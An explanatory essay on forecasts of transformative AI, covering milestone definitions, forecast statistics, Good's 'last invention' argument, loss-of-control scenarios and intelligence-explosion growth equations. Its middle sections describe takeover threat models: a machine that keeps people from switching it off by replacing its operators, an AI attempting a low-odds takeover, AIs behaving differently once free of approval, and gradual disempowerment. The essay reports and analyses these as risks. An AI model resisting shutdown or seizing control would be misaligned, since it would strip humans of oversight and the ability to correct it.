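# Forecasts of transformative AI within a few years, and whether AI could be humanity's last technology

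## What the forecasts predict, and how to read them

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes society on the scale of the agricultural or industrial revolution. People have been trying to predict when it, or machines as capable as a person, will arrive since at least the 1980s. Five years ago most experts put the date around the middle of this century. The predicted dates have since moved much closer, and some leaders of AI companies now expect human-level AI within one to four years, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026).

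Some people also claim that AI could be the last technology humanity builds. This can mean that machines do all the inventing from then on. It can also mean that humanity does not survive, or no longer decides anything. Fazl Barez, an AI safety researcher at Oxford, intended the second meaning in The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’*. Barez was describing what could happen if nobody works out how to make AI systems safe, and said that how likely and how far off this outcome is remain open questions.

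On November 5, 2026, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, estimated that the AI company Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, mostly because of AI itself. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had already asked the whole industry to slow down. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, OpenAI and Google DeepMind backed that call, while President Trump and Nvidia's Jensen Huang disagreed. Within days of METR's estimate, several forecasters moved their predicted dates earlier. Others think the alarm rests on the wrong data. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that figures on real work inside OpenAI and Google show AI managing far shorter tasks than the popular charts imply.

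The two camps argue over several kinds of evidence. They use conceptual arguments about what a machine more capable than its makers would do, and equations for how fast research goes once AI does it. They also use trends in benchmarks (standard tests for AI models), observations from inside the companies, and one detailed scenario with dated predictions that people can compare with events. The other evidence comes from surveys of experts and of people with a proven forecasting record, the accuracy of older forecasts, and the history of earlier technologies. Each kind of evidence is relevant to some milestones but hardly at all to others.

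### The milestones

| Milestone | What has to be true |
|---|---|
| Automated coder | An AI company would sooner lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering |
| Superhuman AI researcher | A company would rather have automated researchers alone than a team of the world's best human researchers without AI |
| Artificial general intelligence (AGI) | AI matches people across nearly all intellectual tasks; definitions differ |
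| Top-expert-dominating AI | AI matches or beats top human experts at virtually all intellectual tasks |
| Superintelligence | AI is much better than the best people at virtually all intellectual tasks |
| Economic transformation | Growth and work change on the scale of the industrial revolution |
| Loss of human control | People can no longer stop or correct AI systems, or steer what happens next |

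The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that publishes some of the most closely watched forecasts, coined several of these names. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines the automated coder in plain terms. Forecasters separate the coder from the researcher because writing software is only part of AI research. Somebody also has to pick a direction, choose which experiments deserve scarce computing power and work out what the results mean. Forecasters call this skill research taste. A company with an automated coder can build experiments very quickly but may still need people to choose them.

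The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) uses thought experiments to define its highest capability levels. An AI counts as top-expert-dominating if, dropped into the present day with a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare, it could fully automate 95% of the jobs that Americans can do remotely. A superintelligence must outperform the best human by twice the margin by which the best human outperforms the median professional. Nobody will run these tests, but they make clear that a system that wins mathematics prizes but cannot manage a payroll department would not count as top-expert-dominating AI.

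AGI is the most widely used term and the least exact. Sarma and colleagues use it for systems that do most economically valuable work at or above human level. They also describe a rival definition that compares AI with a well-educated adult across ten mental abilities, on which OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 27% and its GPT-5 57%. The AI Futures Project has mostly stopped using the term, except as a loose label for the whole set of milestones. Anyone who reads a forecast of "AGI by 2030" therefore needs to find out what the forecaster would count as AGI.

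The events in the table don't have to happen in the order listed, either. The first two almost have to, because the AI Futures Project counts a system as a superhuman AI researcher only if it can also do all the coding. But loss of control might come before the economy changes much, long afterward, or never.

Much of the apparent disagreement arises because forecasters are predicting different events. Sarma and colleagues distinguish between when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that built it, when it is widely used in products, and when society measurably changes. Computer scientists tend to forecast the first and economists the last, so a prediction of AGI by 2030 and a prediction of no major effect on jobs until 2045 can both be right.

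Wording alone can also change a forecast. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date for high-level machine intelligence (unaided machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers) was 2047. The median date at which all human occupations could be fully automated was 2116. An occupation is a collection of tasks, so the two dates should be fairly close, and it is hard to believe that the respondents really expected a 69-year gap.

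Specialists also mix up these milestones. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) lists 2030 as project leader Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast for AGI in November 2020. But at the time, Kokotajlo wrote of a roughly 50% chance that "the point of no return" would come by 2030, which is closer to the bottom row of the table. *Quickly, There's No Time*, by Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi), uses "superintelligence" for AI that fully automates AI research, a milestone that the AI Futures Project places well below superintelligence. Mowshowitz does treat loss of control separately, giving a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 a little under a 50% chance and calling loss of control that year realistic but unlikely.

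Company targets are different from forecasts. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI says it is making strong progress toward its goal of an AI researcher by March 2028. OpenAI describes a model that can "further progress on deep learning and alignment", which is much vaguer than a system that makes the best human researchers unnecessary.

### Fast and slow takeoff

When the first milestone arrives is a separate question from how long the rest take. Forecasters call the period between the first milestone and the last the takeoff, when AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it. A fast takeoff lasts months and a slow one many years.

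The usual reason for expecting a fast takeoff is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, which then build better ones. If this loop produces years of progress in months, people call it an intelligence explosion. The loop might not be that strong, because new ideas get harder to find as the easy ones run out, and experiments need computing power no matter how clever the researcher is. Eliezer Yudkowsky made an early case for a fast takeoff in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, and Paul Christiano argued for a slow one in *Takeoff speeds*.

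In December 2025, Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project gave a 30% chance of getting from the automated coder to superintelligence in under one year and a 60% chance of doing so in under three. Lifland was therefore far from sure of a fast takeoff, despite forecasting fairly early dates.

In the project's simulations, an early first milestone tends to be followed by a fast takeoff, because an AI that is good at speeding up research speeds up progress both before and after that milestone. Kokotajlo is less sure of the link, because if the milestone comes late, vast amounts of computing power will have accumulated by then and the takeoff could be extremely fast.

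### A forecast is a spread of probability

A single year is a poor summary of a forecaster's belief, which is a distribution that puts some probability on next year, some on the year after, and so on. Suppose a forecaster considers only seven possible dates for some milestone.

| Year | Probability | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 20% | 20% |
| 2029 | 15% | 35% |
| 2030 | 10% | 45% |
| 2032 | 10% | 55% |
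| 2035 | 15% | 70% |
| 2045 | 15% | 85% |
| 2070 | 15% | 100% |

The mode, or single most likely year, is 2028. The median, the date by which the event is as likely as not to have happened, is 2032, when the running total passes 50%. The mean, which weights each year by its probability, is about 2039. All three describe the same belief. A journalist could truthfully report 2028 as this forecaster's most likely year, even though the forecaster sees an 80% chance that the event won't happen that year.

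The three differ because the distribution is skewed. The event cannot happen in the past, so the early side is short, while the late side can extend for decades. This affects the mean most. If the forecaster moves the last 15% from 2070 to 2170, the mean rises to about 2054 and the median doesn't change. If the forecaster gives some probability to "never", the mean is undefined. This is why forecasters mostly quote medians.

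Real forecasts have the same shape. In December 2025, Lifland gave the automated coder a 10% chance of arriving by mid-2027, 50% by mid-2032 and 90% by 2085. The 10% date is five years before the median, while the 90% date is more than fifty years after it.

Confusing these numbers can make a forecast seem to have changed more than it did. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) built the scenario in *AI 2027* around the year they considered most likely, which was earlier than their medians. When the group published a new model that December, several newspapers compared the old most likely year with the new model's output. The Independent reported that the forecast for superintelligence had slipped from 2027 to 2034, but Kokotajlo's median for AGI had moved from 2028 to the end of 2030.

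In another mix-up, the newspapers had taken their new dates from a single run of the model with every input at its middle value, which can differ from the median of thousands of runs with varied inputs. The inputs were also Lifland's, not Kokotajlo's. Forecasters also adjust their models' results. Lifland's model gave a date of late 2030 for the automated coder, and Lifland added about a year and a half, mainly to account for possible mistakes in the model and a possible shortage of training data.

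### Forecasts with a condition

Many of the most striking forecasts are conditional. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) announced in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their dates would from then on assume AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible. They had not been clear about this before. Their supplementary material implied that their dates allowed for factors such as government intervention, but some of the forecasters had not been making that allowance.

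The November forecasts have a similar condition. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) think a superhuman AI researcher will more likely than not arrive in 2027 if there is no substantial deliberate slowdown. Their estimates of the probability of top-expert-dominating AI before 2028 range from 35% to 65%. The same organisation proposed in July that the world delay superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). That proposal is consistent with the forecasts, because they assume no such slowdown.

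To turn a conditional forecast into an unconditional one, the reader has to estimate how likely the condition is to hold. Suppose a milestone has a 50% chance of arriving by some date without a slowdown and a 5% chance with one, and the chance of no slowdown is 60%. The unconditional probability is then 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.32, or 32%, rather than the 50% a reader would get by ignoring the condition.

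Conditions are useful to governments, which want to know what their own choices would change. As Sarma and colleagues point out, an official who knows only that an event has a 20% chance learns little about whether a given policy would raise or lower it. But a condition can also make a bad forecast harder to identify. If 2027 passes without a superhuman AI researcher, and the companies slowed down a little that year, people will disagree about whether the forecast was wrong or its condition wasn't met, because "substantial" is vague.

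### Scoring a forecast

A forecaster who said 20% was not simply wrong if the event happens, since one-in-five chances do come up. The Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier, is the standard way to measure how far a forecast was from the outcome. It is the square of the difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A 20% forecast scores (0.2 − 1)² = 0.64 if the event happens and (0.2 − 0)² = 0.04 if it does not. Lower scores are better, zero is perfect, and someone who answers 50% to everything gets 0.25 every time.

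Because the errors are squared, forecasters can expect their best average score over many questions when they report the probabilities they actually believe. If many events each have a 20% chance of happening, a forecaster who says 20% every time will average 0.2 × 0.64 + 0.8 × 0.04 = 0.16. One who rounds down to 0% will average a worse 0.20, because each event that does happen adds a full point. The score on a single question is very little evidence of a forecaster's skill, since it depends mostly on luck.

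A forecast can be scored only if it is precise enough to check. Anthropic said it expected "powerful AI" by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gave that phrase a testable meaning and put the chance of such AI arriving on time at around 6%. On the Brier scale, where 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible score, the 6% forecast gets 0.0036 if the AI doesn't arrive on time and 0.88 if it does.

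Few forecasts of AGI can be checked yet, so forecasters have been scored mostly on smaller, shorter-term questions. Sarma and colleagues warn that accuracy on such questions does not guarantee accuracy about an event without precedent.

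## The argument that AI could be the last technology, and that only two outcomes are possible

The idea that AI could be humanity's last invention goes back to I. J. Good, a British statistician who worked with Alan Turing on breaking German codes during the Second World War. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), Good claimed that human survival depended on building a machine far more intelligent than people, and building it early. Most of the paper is about how a brain, or a machine modelled on one, might represent meaning, and the famous argument about a last invention takes up one paragraph.

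### Good's argument

1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that far outdoes even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design even better machines.
4. This would cause an "intelligence explosion" and leave human intelligence far behind.
5. The first ultraintelligent machine is therefore the last invention people need to make, provided it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

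The first step is only a definition, but it means that the argument starts with a machine already far beyond human ability, which people have to build without help from anything like it. Good thought such a machine would probably cost only twice as much as one with ordinary intelligence. He was replying to the computer pioneer B. V. Bowden, who had remarked that nobody needs a machine as intelligent as a man because human brains are easier to make in the usual way.

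Good had already described this progression in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962). He thought the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. For many times the money, people could then probably build one with the latent intelligence of a baby, and for a small percentage more, a baby Newton. They would educate the machine, teach it how it was built, and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. Good guessed that all this would happen in 1978. He was more cautious in his 1965 paper, where he gave better than even odds of an ultraintelligent machine before the end of the century. Good clearly underestimated how hard the first machine would be to build, but that error is little evidence about what such a machine would do.

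The third step is about what the machine *could* do, not what would happen. The philosopher David Chalmers addressed this gap in *The Singularity* (2010) by rewriting the argument with explicit exceptions. In his version, there will be human-level AI, then AI more intelligent than any human, then AI as far beyond the cleverest human as that human is beyond a mouse. Each step holds only "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war, a lack of interest, or a decision to prevent the research. The AI Futures Project's condition that no substantial deliberate slowdown occurs excludes one of these defeaters.

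In 1962, I. J. Good noted that a selfish machine might not want to design its own replacement, and he suggested letting it improve itself instead, for example by becoming larger.

Chalmers also pointed out that the argument depends on being able to compare intelligence between systems. Without a common scale, the claims that a machine is "more intelligent than any human" and that each machine is better than the last have no clear meaning. Even with a common scale, the fourth step holds only if the improvements stay large as new ideas get harder to find. The growth equations for an intelligence explosion make this condition precise.

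### Whether machines could take over all invention

In the milder reading of "last", which is Good's, people would no longer need to invent anything, but they could still do so for enjoyment.

Carl Benedikt Frey, who studies AI and work at the University of Oxford, rejects even this mild version in Arab News' *Will artificial general intelligence really be the ‘last invention’?*. Frey grants for the sake of argument that future AI will produce solutions far beyond what today's models can manage, but argues that finding a solution is only part of inventing something. The space shuttle Challenger had excellent engines and software, but it broke apart in 1986 because a small rubber seal failed in the cold. Similarly, an AI might speed up early medical research enormously and still produce no medicine if nobody can run the trials, manufacture the drug at scale and get it approved.

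The bottleneck argument is a good reason not to expect fast results, but a weaker reason to doubt that machines could become the only inventors. A drug trial needs patients and time whether a person or a machine designed the drug. A bottleneck would keep people inventing only if people alone could overcome it.

Frey also argues that AI would have to outperform people who are using AI. AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's program for the board game Go, beat the champion Lee Sedol 4–1 in 2016. In 2023, researchers showed that an amateur could reliably beat the best Go programs by steering them into positions unlike those in their training. Frey concludes that people and machines have different blind spots, so a combination of the two will beat either alone, but I think the example shows less than that.

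The amateur played against the program, not with it. A person and a program playing together would have to beat the program alone to show that people still add something.

Frey's most serious argument concerns knowledge that nobody has written down. Delegations from Italy, Germany and the Soviet Union travelled to Henry Ford's factories to learn what no blueprint contained, such as the routines, the order of tasks, and the daily fixes that workers made on the shop floor. Toyota's production system was hard to copy for the same reason. This also matters for Good's third step, because somebody still has to manufacture a better computer once it has been designed.

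One reply is that cameras and sensors everywhere could record the missing knowledge, but Frey answers that workers may not cooperate and that European privacy law would forbid much of it. His objections apply only to copying know-how from people. Ford's workers learned by practice, and machines that ran a factory or a laboratory might learn the same way. So the disagreement is about whether AI will get enough hands-on experience of the physical world, and how soon. An editor's note at the end of Good's 1962 chapter raised a similar doubt, suggesting that human scientists might keep an advantage in some fields through experiences that nobody can translate into machine language.

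These points do little to weaken the darker reading of "last", because a machine that could not run a car factory might still do irreversible harm.

### From last invention to last technology

The fear behind the second reading, that people die out or lose control, is older than Good's paper. Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, traces it to Samuel Butler, who in 1863 called for every machine to be destroyed, and to Turing, who in 1951 expected machines to take control at some stage.

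The documentary filmmaker James Barrat connected this fear to Good's phrase in his 2013 book *Our Final Invention*. In an extract, *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, Barrat complains that people who quote Good's paragraph almost always drop the condition about docility. Chalmers and Frey both drop it, but Vernor Vinge's *Technological Singularity* keeps it. The condition changes the meaning a great deal, because Good did not assume that people would know how to control the machine. The machine would have to tell them how, but they could rely on its advice only if it was already on their side.

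Barrat also found that Good had grown much gloomier. In autobiographical notes for an award in 1998, Good quoted the paper's opening line about the "survival" of man and suspected that the word should now be "extinction". He thought international competition would make it impossible to stop the machines from taking over. Barrat treats this as a U-turn, but Muehlhauser's timeline suggests a less dramatic change. Good had written as early as 1959 that the explosion could lead to utopia or to the extermination of the human race, and that the important thing was to give the machines the aim of serving people. He later changed his mind about which outcome to expect.

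*The last invention*, an essay on the blog Rough Type, describes the same change in the public mood. Good feared nuclear war when he wrote, and he hoped that computers would help. People now hear the phrase "last invention" as a threat, and the essay suggests that this may be due more to a change in people than to a change in computers.

Fazl Barez told The Independent in January 2026 that "among experts, nobody really disagrees" that AI could potentially be the last technology if people don't figure out alignment, which means getting AI systems to pursue the goals their makers intend. In this context, "last technology" most obviously reads as a threat. The headline included the warning but omitted the condition about alignment.

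The "if" makes Barez's claim easy to accept, because people can agree with it whether they expect researchers to solve alignment without much trouble or to fail. The word "could" makes agreement easier still, since someone who puts the risk at 1% and someone who puts it at 90% both think that it could happen. The claim gives no odds or date, though Barez disagreed with the dates in *AI 2027*. It is also one researcher's impression of what colleagues believe, whereas surveys have asked experts for their odds of extreme outcomes. People who see AI as a normal technology might not accept even the conditional claim.

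### The case for only two outcomes

Many people who worry about this second reading think humanity will either keep control of superintelligence and do extremely well, or lose control permanently. The best-known recent argument for the bad outcome is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

Yudkowsky and Soares divide history into a Before, when AI systems are too weak to kill everyone or to resist correction, and an After, when they are strong enough to do so if they prefer to. *A non-review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* quotes their explanation that researchers must align an AI Before, and that the alignment must then carry over to conditions After. Researchers can test their methods only on the weak systems, and if a method fails on a strong one, they can't fix it and try again.

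According to Adler's review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares think that humanity could solve alignment with enough attempts, much as the pioneers of flight succeeded after repeated attempts, some of them fatal. But they doubt that humanity will get more than one attempt at alignment.

People might not manage to turn the machine off, for reasons Good explained in 1970 in a passage that Muehlhauser quotes. The machine could recommend hiring older operators who would not worry about losing their jobs, and paying them well. Later it could replace them with robots. No step would present an obvious emergency, and by the end no human operator would be left to switch the machine off.

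In the good outcome, a superintelligence that does what people want could similarly make their position safe by helping them stop anyone from building a hostile one. This is easiest to imagine if there is only one such system, or one group of cooperating systems. In 1962, I. J. Good hoped for a single machine under United Nations control, because several might come into conflict.

If loss of control and safety are both permanent once reached, any state in between is temporary. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a world that has reached neither has a 2% chance each year of permanent loss of control and a 3% chance of permanent safety. The chance that it has still reached neither is 95% after one year and about 0.6% (0.95¹⁰⁰) after a century. In the long run, the chance of loss is 40% and the chance of safety is 60%.

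But this result depends on the yearly chances staying high. If both halve every year as institutions and safety methods improve, the world has a roughly 90% chance of never reaching either condition. Anyone who argues that only two outcomes are possible therefore needs to explain why the danger would persist and why a loss of control would be permanent.

Yudkowsky and Soares themselves answer "no" in *Do you see alignment as all-or-nothing?*, a page on their book's website. They accept that an imperfectly aligned AI could produce an excellent future if its designers knew what they were doing and built in some tolerance for error. But they claim that a mostly aligned AI would probably not give people a mostly good future. They also say their argument does not depend on a fast takeoff, and the AI that causes the catastrophe in their book is not far beyond human level.

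The reason given in *Won’t AIs care at least a little about humans?* is that niceness is not a single quantity. An AI that acts nicely 95% of the time is not necessarily 95% nice. It might be helpful because training rewarded helpfulness, and act quite differently once it no longer depends on anyone's approval.

### Outcomes in between

It is trivially true that people will either lose control of AI permanently or not, because any event either happens or doesn't. The claim that only two outcomes are possible is interesting only if the futures within each outcome are nearly all alike, which critics have disputed.

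People could lose control of AI and still survive. A contributor to the online discussion *What are the best arguments for/against AIs being slightly 'nice'?* suggests that a misaligned AI might value human survival a little and leave the equivalent of a hole in a Dyson sphere, an imagined structure that captures nearly all of a star's light. Earth receives less than a billionth of the sun's output, so the AI would give up very little energy by sparing it.

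Another contributor to the same discussion draws a comparison with cows, arguing that people care slightly about what cows want, even though cows have no power over them, and don't kill them for arbitrarily small benefits. The comparison may not be very comforting, since people do kill a great many cows. It works only if keeping humans alive would take as little of the AI's resources as the sunlight example suggests, and if the AI's preferences include some concern for what people want. Yudkowsky and Soares deny the second condition, arguing that most of the slightly human-like preferences an AI might have would not give humanity even a slightly nice future.

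People might also lose control of some systems and get it back. *A non-review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* gives the example of an AI that expects more powerful rivals to appear later. It might attempt a takeover with only a 10% chance of success, because it will never have a better one. The attempt would probably fail and warn everybody. The paper also includes the reply that a later AI with a 95% chance would still be in a new situation. That seems right, but a world that has defeated one attempt would presumably be much more careful about the next.

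Many outcomes are also possible if humanity keeps control of AI. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes many separate issues that could turn out well or badly, such as whether AI improves or distorts what society believes, and whether people agree to share power. Aligned superintelligence could solve some of these problems, but others come up before it exists. Humanity could handle some well and others badly. *Success without dignity* similarly argues that at an earlier stage, once people have aligned AI of roughly human level, the world will probably change so much that we should treat nearly all outcomes as possible.

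People can also lose influence without an AI takeover. Barez told The Independent that the real problem is gradual disempowerment, in which people lose the ability to think and act for themselves as they rely more on AI. An AI that drafts emails on request today might later write them according to its own values, send them, and watch the inbox for replies. *Gradual Disempowerment*, a 2025 paper by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, is about this kind of slow loss.

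A gradual loss of human control makes the two-outcome picture harder to apply, because there may be no single event that separates Before from After. People could reverse any one step, such as by going back to writing their own email, yet find it very hard to reverse them all together. Gradual loss could still end as a takeover would, with people no longer deciding anything, so it is another way for AI to become the last technology.

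Other critics accept that the worst outcome is possible but not that it is nearly certain. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* calls an AI takeover plausible but argues that Yudkowsky's case for a probability above 98% fails. A Lawfare review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book says that its thesis depends on how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would defeat humanity, and what happens before the first superhuman system, and that the book settles none of these questions. *IABIED book review* borrows an approach to the first question from the AI researcher Chris Olah, spreading probability over levels of difficulty from easy to practically impossible.

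### Multiplying the steps

The second reading is true only if several things happen, so forecasters often estimate the probability of each and multiply the estimates. The numbers here are invented to show the method.

| Step | Probability, if the earlier steps happen | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody builds superintelligence by a chosen date | 40% | 40% |
| People lose control of it | 30% | 12% |
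| The loss is permanent | 50% | 6% |

The chance of permanently losing control of a superintelligence by the date is 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.06, or 6%. The other 94% consists of a 60% chance of no superintelligence by then, a 28% chance that people have it and keep control, and a 6% chance that they lose control and regain it. Someone who believes that loss of control is always permanent would put 100% in the last row and get 12%.

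The answer is also quite sensitive to the three inputs. Raising each by ten percentage points gives 12%, and lowering each by ten gives 2.4%.

A common reply is that such chains understate the risk because the steps are correlated. Multiplying the probabilities is valid if each one assumes that the earlier steps have happened, but not if each step is estimated separately. Suppose that alignment is equally likely to be hard or easy. If it is hard, a superintelligence has a 50% chance of escaping control, and a loss of control has an 80% chance of being permanent. If it is easy, the figures are 10% and 20%. The averages are 30% and 50%, as in the table. But most losses of control happen in the hard case, where they are also more likely to be permanent. The chance of a permanent loss, once superintelligence exists, is therefore 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.21, rather than the 0.15 obtained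 by multiplying the averages. Multiplying by 40% then gives 8.4% instead of 6%.

Correlation can instead make the simple product too high. If weak systems make most of the takeover attempts, as in the example of the AI with a 10% chance, the most frequent losses of control would be the easiest to reverse.

The chain also counts only the route through superintelligence, although gradual disempowerment, or an AI only a little better than people, might lead to the same result. If there is a 5% chance of this in the 60% of cases without superintelligence, it adds 3 percentage points, for a total of 11.4%. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) note that people tend to underestimate the probability of outcomes that can come about in many ways.

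Long chains are also easy to abuse. A sceptic can make an outcome look unlikely by splitting one step into several and giving each a probability that sounds generous. Six steps at 80% each come to only 26%. A pessimist can make survival look unlikely in the same way, by listing six things that all have to go right.

### Making the claim possible to score

A forecaster who says that AI will be the last technology must first choose which reading of that claim to forecast. The milder reading depends on Good's word "need", and nobody can directly observe whether human inventors are needed, so the forecaster has to substitute something observable. One possible substitute is that, by the end of 2040, an independent panel finds companies in ten named industries developing new products with no person choosing, directing or correcting the work. People who still invent as a hobby would not affect the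 result.

For the second reading, the forecaster has to say whether the event is extinction or loss of control, since people could survive losing control. "Permanent" needs a time limit, perhaps ten years after governments try and fail to shut the systems down, because otherwise no loss of control could count as permanent.

Barez's condition needs its own test, set in advance. The claim can never turn out wrong if a catastrophe is taken as proof that alignment was unsolved and the absence of one as proof that it was solved. The forecaster could name an evaluation that systems must pass by a certain date and the people who will judge the results.

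Extinction forecasts are also hard to evaluate, because nobody would be left to score them if extinction happened. Anyone who checks such a forecast will therefore find that extinction didn't happen, so low probabilities will always get better Brier scores than high ones, however high the real risk was. Forecasters can partly get around this by also giving odds on earlier events that people would survive, such as an AI system that, outside a test, resists all shutdown attempts for a week.

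## Growth equations for an intelligence explosion

AI researchers now use economists' standard equation for the growth of ideas to work out how much each machine in Good's argument would have to improve on the last. The equation also helps clear up confusion over the term "recursive self-improvement". Some people use the term for any feedback from better models to faster improvement, while others reserve it for feedback above a certain strength (METR, 2026).

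### The feedback law

The economist Charles Jones introduced the equation in 1995 to describe technology in general. Applied to AI, it gives the speed at which software improves:

rate of change of A = A^(1−b) × E^c

A is the level of AI software, usually measured by how much work it gets out of a fixed amount of computing power. E is research effort. b measures how fast ideas get harder to find, and c measures how much extra effort speeds up progress. If c is 1, doubling effort doubles the pace of progress, but if c is lower, the pace less than doubles because researchers duplicate each other's work and spend time coordinating.

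Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate, A^(−b) × E^c. With a fixed number of human researchers, this rate falls as A rises, so a company has to keep hiring to maintain it.

Full automation removes the need to hire. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) writes AI labour as computing power multiplied by software efficiency. Doubling software efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, so E rises in proportion to A. The growth rate then becomes A^(c−b), which rises over time if c is greater than b, stays constant if they are equal, and falls if c is smaller.

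Suppose A starts at 1 and initially grows at a rate of 1 a year. If c − b = 0.2, then after t years A = (1 − 0.2t)^(−5), which goes to infinity as t approaches 5. If c − b = −0.2, then A = (1 + 0.2t)^5.

| Year | A if c − b = 0.2 | A if c = b | A if c − b = −0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 3.1 | 2.7 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 12.9 | 7.4 | 5.4 |
| 3 | 97.7 | 20.1 | 10.5 |
| 4 | 3,125 | 54.6 | 18.9 |
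| 5 | infinite | 148 | 32 |

In the explosive case, the first doubling takes about eight months and each later one takes 13% less time than the last, so infinitely many doublings fit into exactly five years. In the slowing case, each doubling takes 15% longer than the last, but software still becomes 32 times better in five years. The three columns are still quite close together after the first year.

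Many papers report the ratio c/b instead of the difference. If a company permanently raises its research effort by 1%, A eventually becomes about c/b percent higher than it otherwise would have been. Full automation turns that gain back into research effort, so the ratio measures the strength of the feedback loop. If it is above 1, each round of gains is larger than the last.

### Why no real process reaches infinity

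Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects A to become infinite. The usual view is that the equation describes part of the path and then stops fitting. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes a well-known precedent. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and two co-authors fitted an explosive growth curve to two thousand years of world population. The curve reached infinity on Friday, November 13, 2026, but that date has now passed and the population is still finite.

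Software could reach several limits. Ord mentions the best that silicon chips can do, the best that neural networks can do with a given amount of computing power, and the lack of training data in many fields. Some of these limits may be far above today's systems, but others may not be.

Ord's more original point is that the equation assumes AI researchers benefit from every tiny improvement at once, whereas a better model has to be trained and deployed before it can help build the next. Ord calls the length of this cycle the generation time. If each cycle takes at least a month, at most sixty fit into five years, and sixty finite improvements cannot add up to infinity, however large they are.

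Growth can reach infinity in a finite time only if the generation time shrinks toward zero quickly enough. Ord takes an example from Ray Solomonoff, a pioneer of AI theory. If AI researchers run on the chips they design, each doubling in chip speed halves the time to the next one. The doublings take two years, then one, then half a year, and so on, for a total of four years. In reality, the doubling time could not keep halving, because chip factories take time to rebuild.

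This rules out growth to infinity, but not very fast growth. Ord considers a system that grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next, 30% in the next and so on. It never reaches infinity, but Ord's formula for its path, e^(0.05t²) with t in months, gives growth of about 1,300 times in the first year. The lack of a singularity would do little to make such a system easier to control.

The loops also run at very different speeds. An AI can redesign its scaffold, the ordinary software that connects a model to its tools, in seconds. Improving the main stage of training takes months, and replacing today's most advanced chip-making machines might take decades. Ord expects the quick loops to stop producing gains soon if everything else stays the same. He finds it plausible that growth will start at the pace of human research, accelerate as automation shortens the loop, continue for a while at a faster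 but steady rate, and then level off.

In most of these models A measures efficiency, so the equation describes an explosion in the amount of AI labour, not directly in intelligence, which is what people fear. Ord calls this something of a lower bound, since AI researchers could work on intelligence too. But more efficiency might not help equally with everything. Much recent progress has come from training on problems whose answers a computer can check, and performance on other kinds of problem might plateau.

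### Estimates of the two parameters

A 2026 paper on the intelligence explosion by Alan Chan and colleagues, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, gives central estimates of 1.40 for c and 1.01 for b. The difference is 0.39 and the ratio is about 1.39, so these estimates imply an explosion. Li and colleagues use the same values for illustration.

The estimate of c is surprisingly high, since Jones's theory normally assumes that c is at most 1. It implies that doubling research effort makes software improve about 2.6 times as fast, as if researchers helped each other more than they got in each other's way. With c = 1 and b = 1.01, growth would slow very slightly instead of exploding. In an illustrative model, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson make the more conventional assumption that twice as many researchers produce twice as many papers.

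Naam, in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, argues that the return to extra AI researchers is far lower still. In experiments with many agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) working in parallel, the ability to solve harder problems rises only logarithmically or more slowly. Logarithmic returns mean that every tenfold increase in agents adds the same fixed gain, which is worse than the return at any fixed positive value of c. Even at c = 0.5, doubling the pace takes four times as many researchers, and at c = 0.1 it takes 1,024 times as many. Lambert (2026), in *Lossy self-improvement*, expects that adding agents will bring more repetition and waste, and doubts that real self-improvement will lead to a fast takeoff.

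However, the agent experiments add copies of one model, while the feedback loop also makes each copy better. A thousand copies of a mediocre researcher might never find an idea that one very good researcher would. Naam's evidence is therefore strongest against a takeoff that relies only on adding more copies.

The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas also estimated a model of the loop. According to Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, they concluded that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. This makes an explosion less likely but does not rule one out, because Chan and colleagues' value of b already assumes that ideas get harder to find fairly quickly, and an explosion depends on whether c is larger than b.

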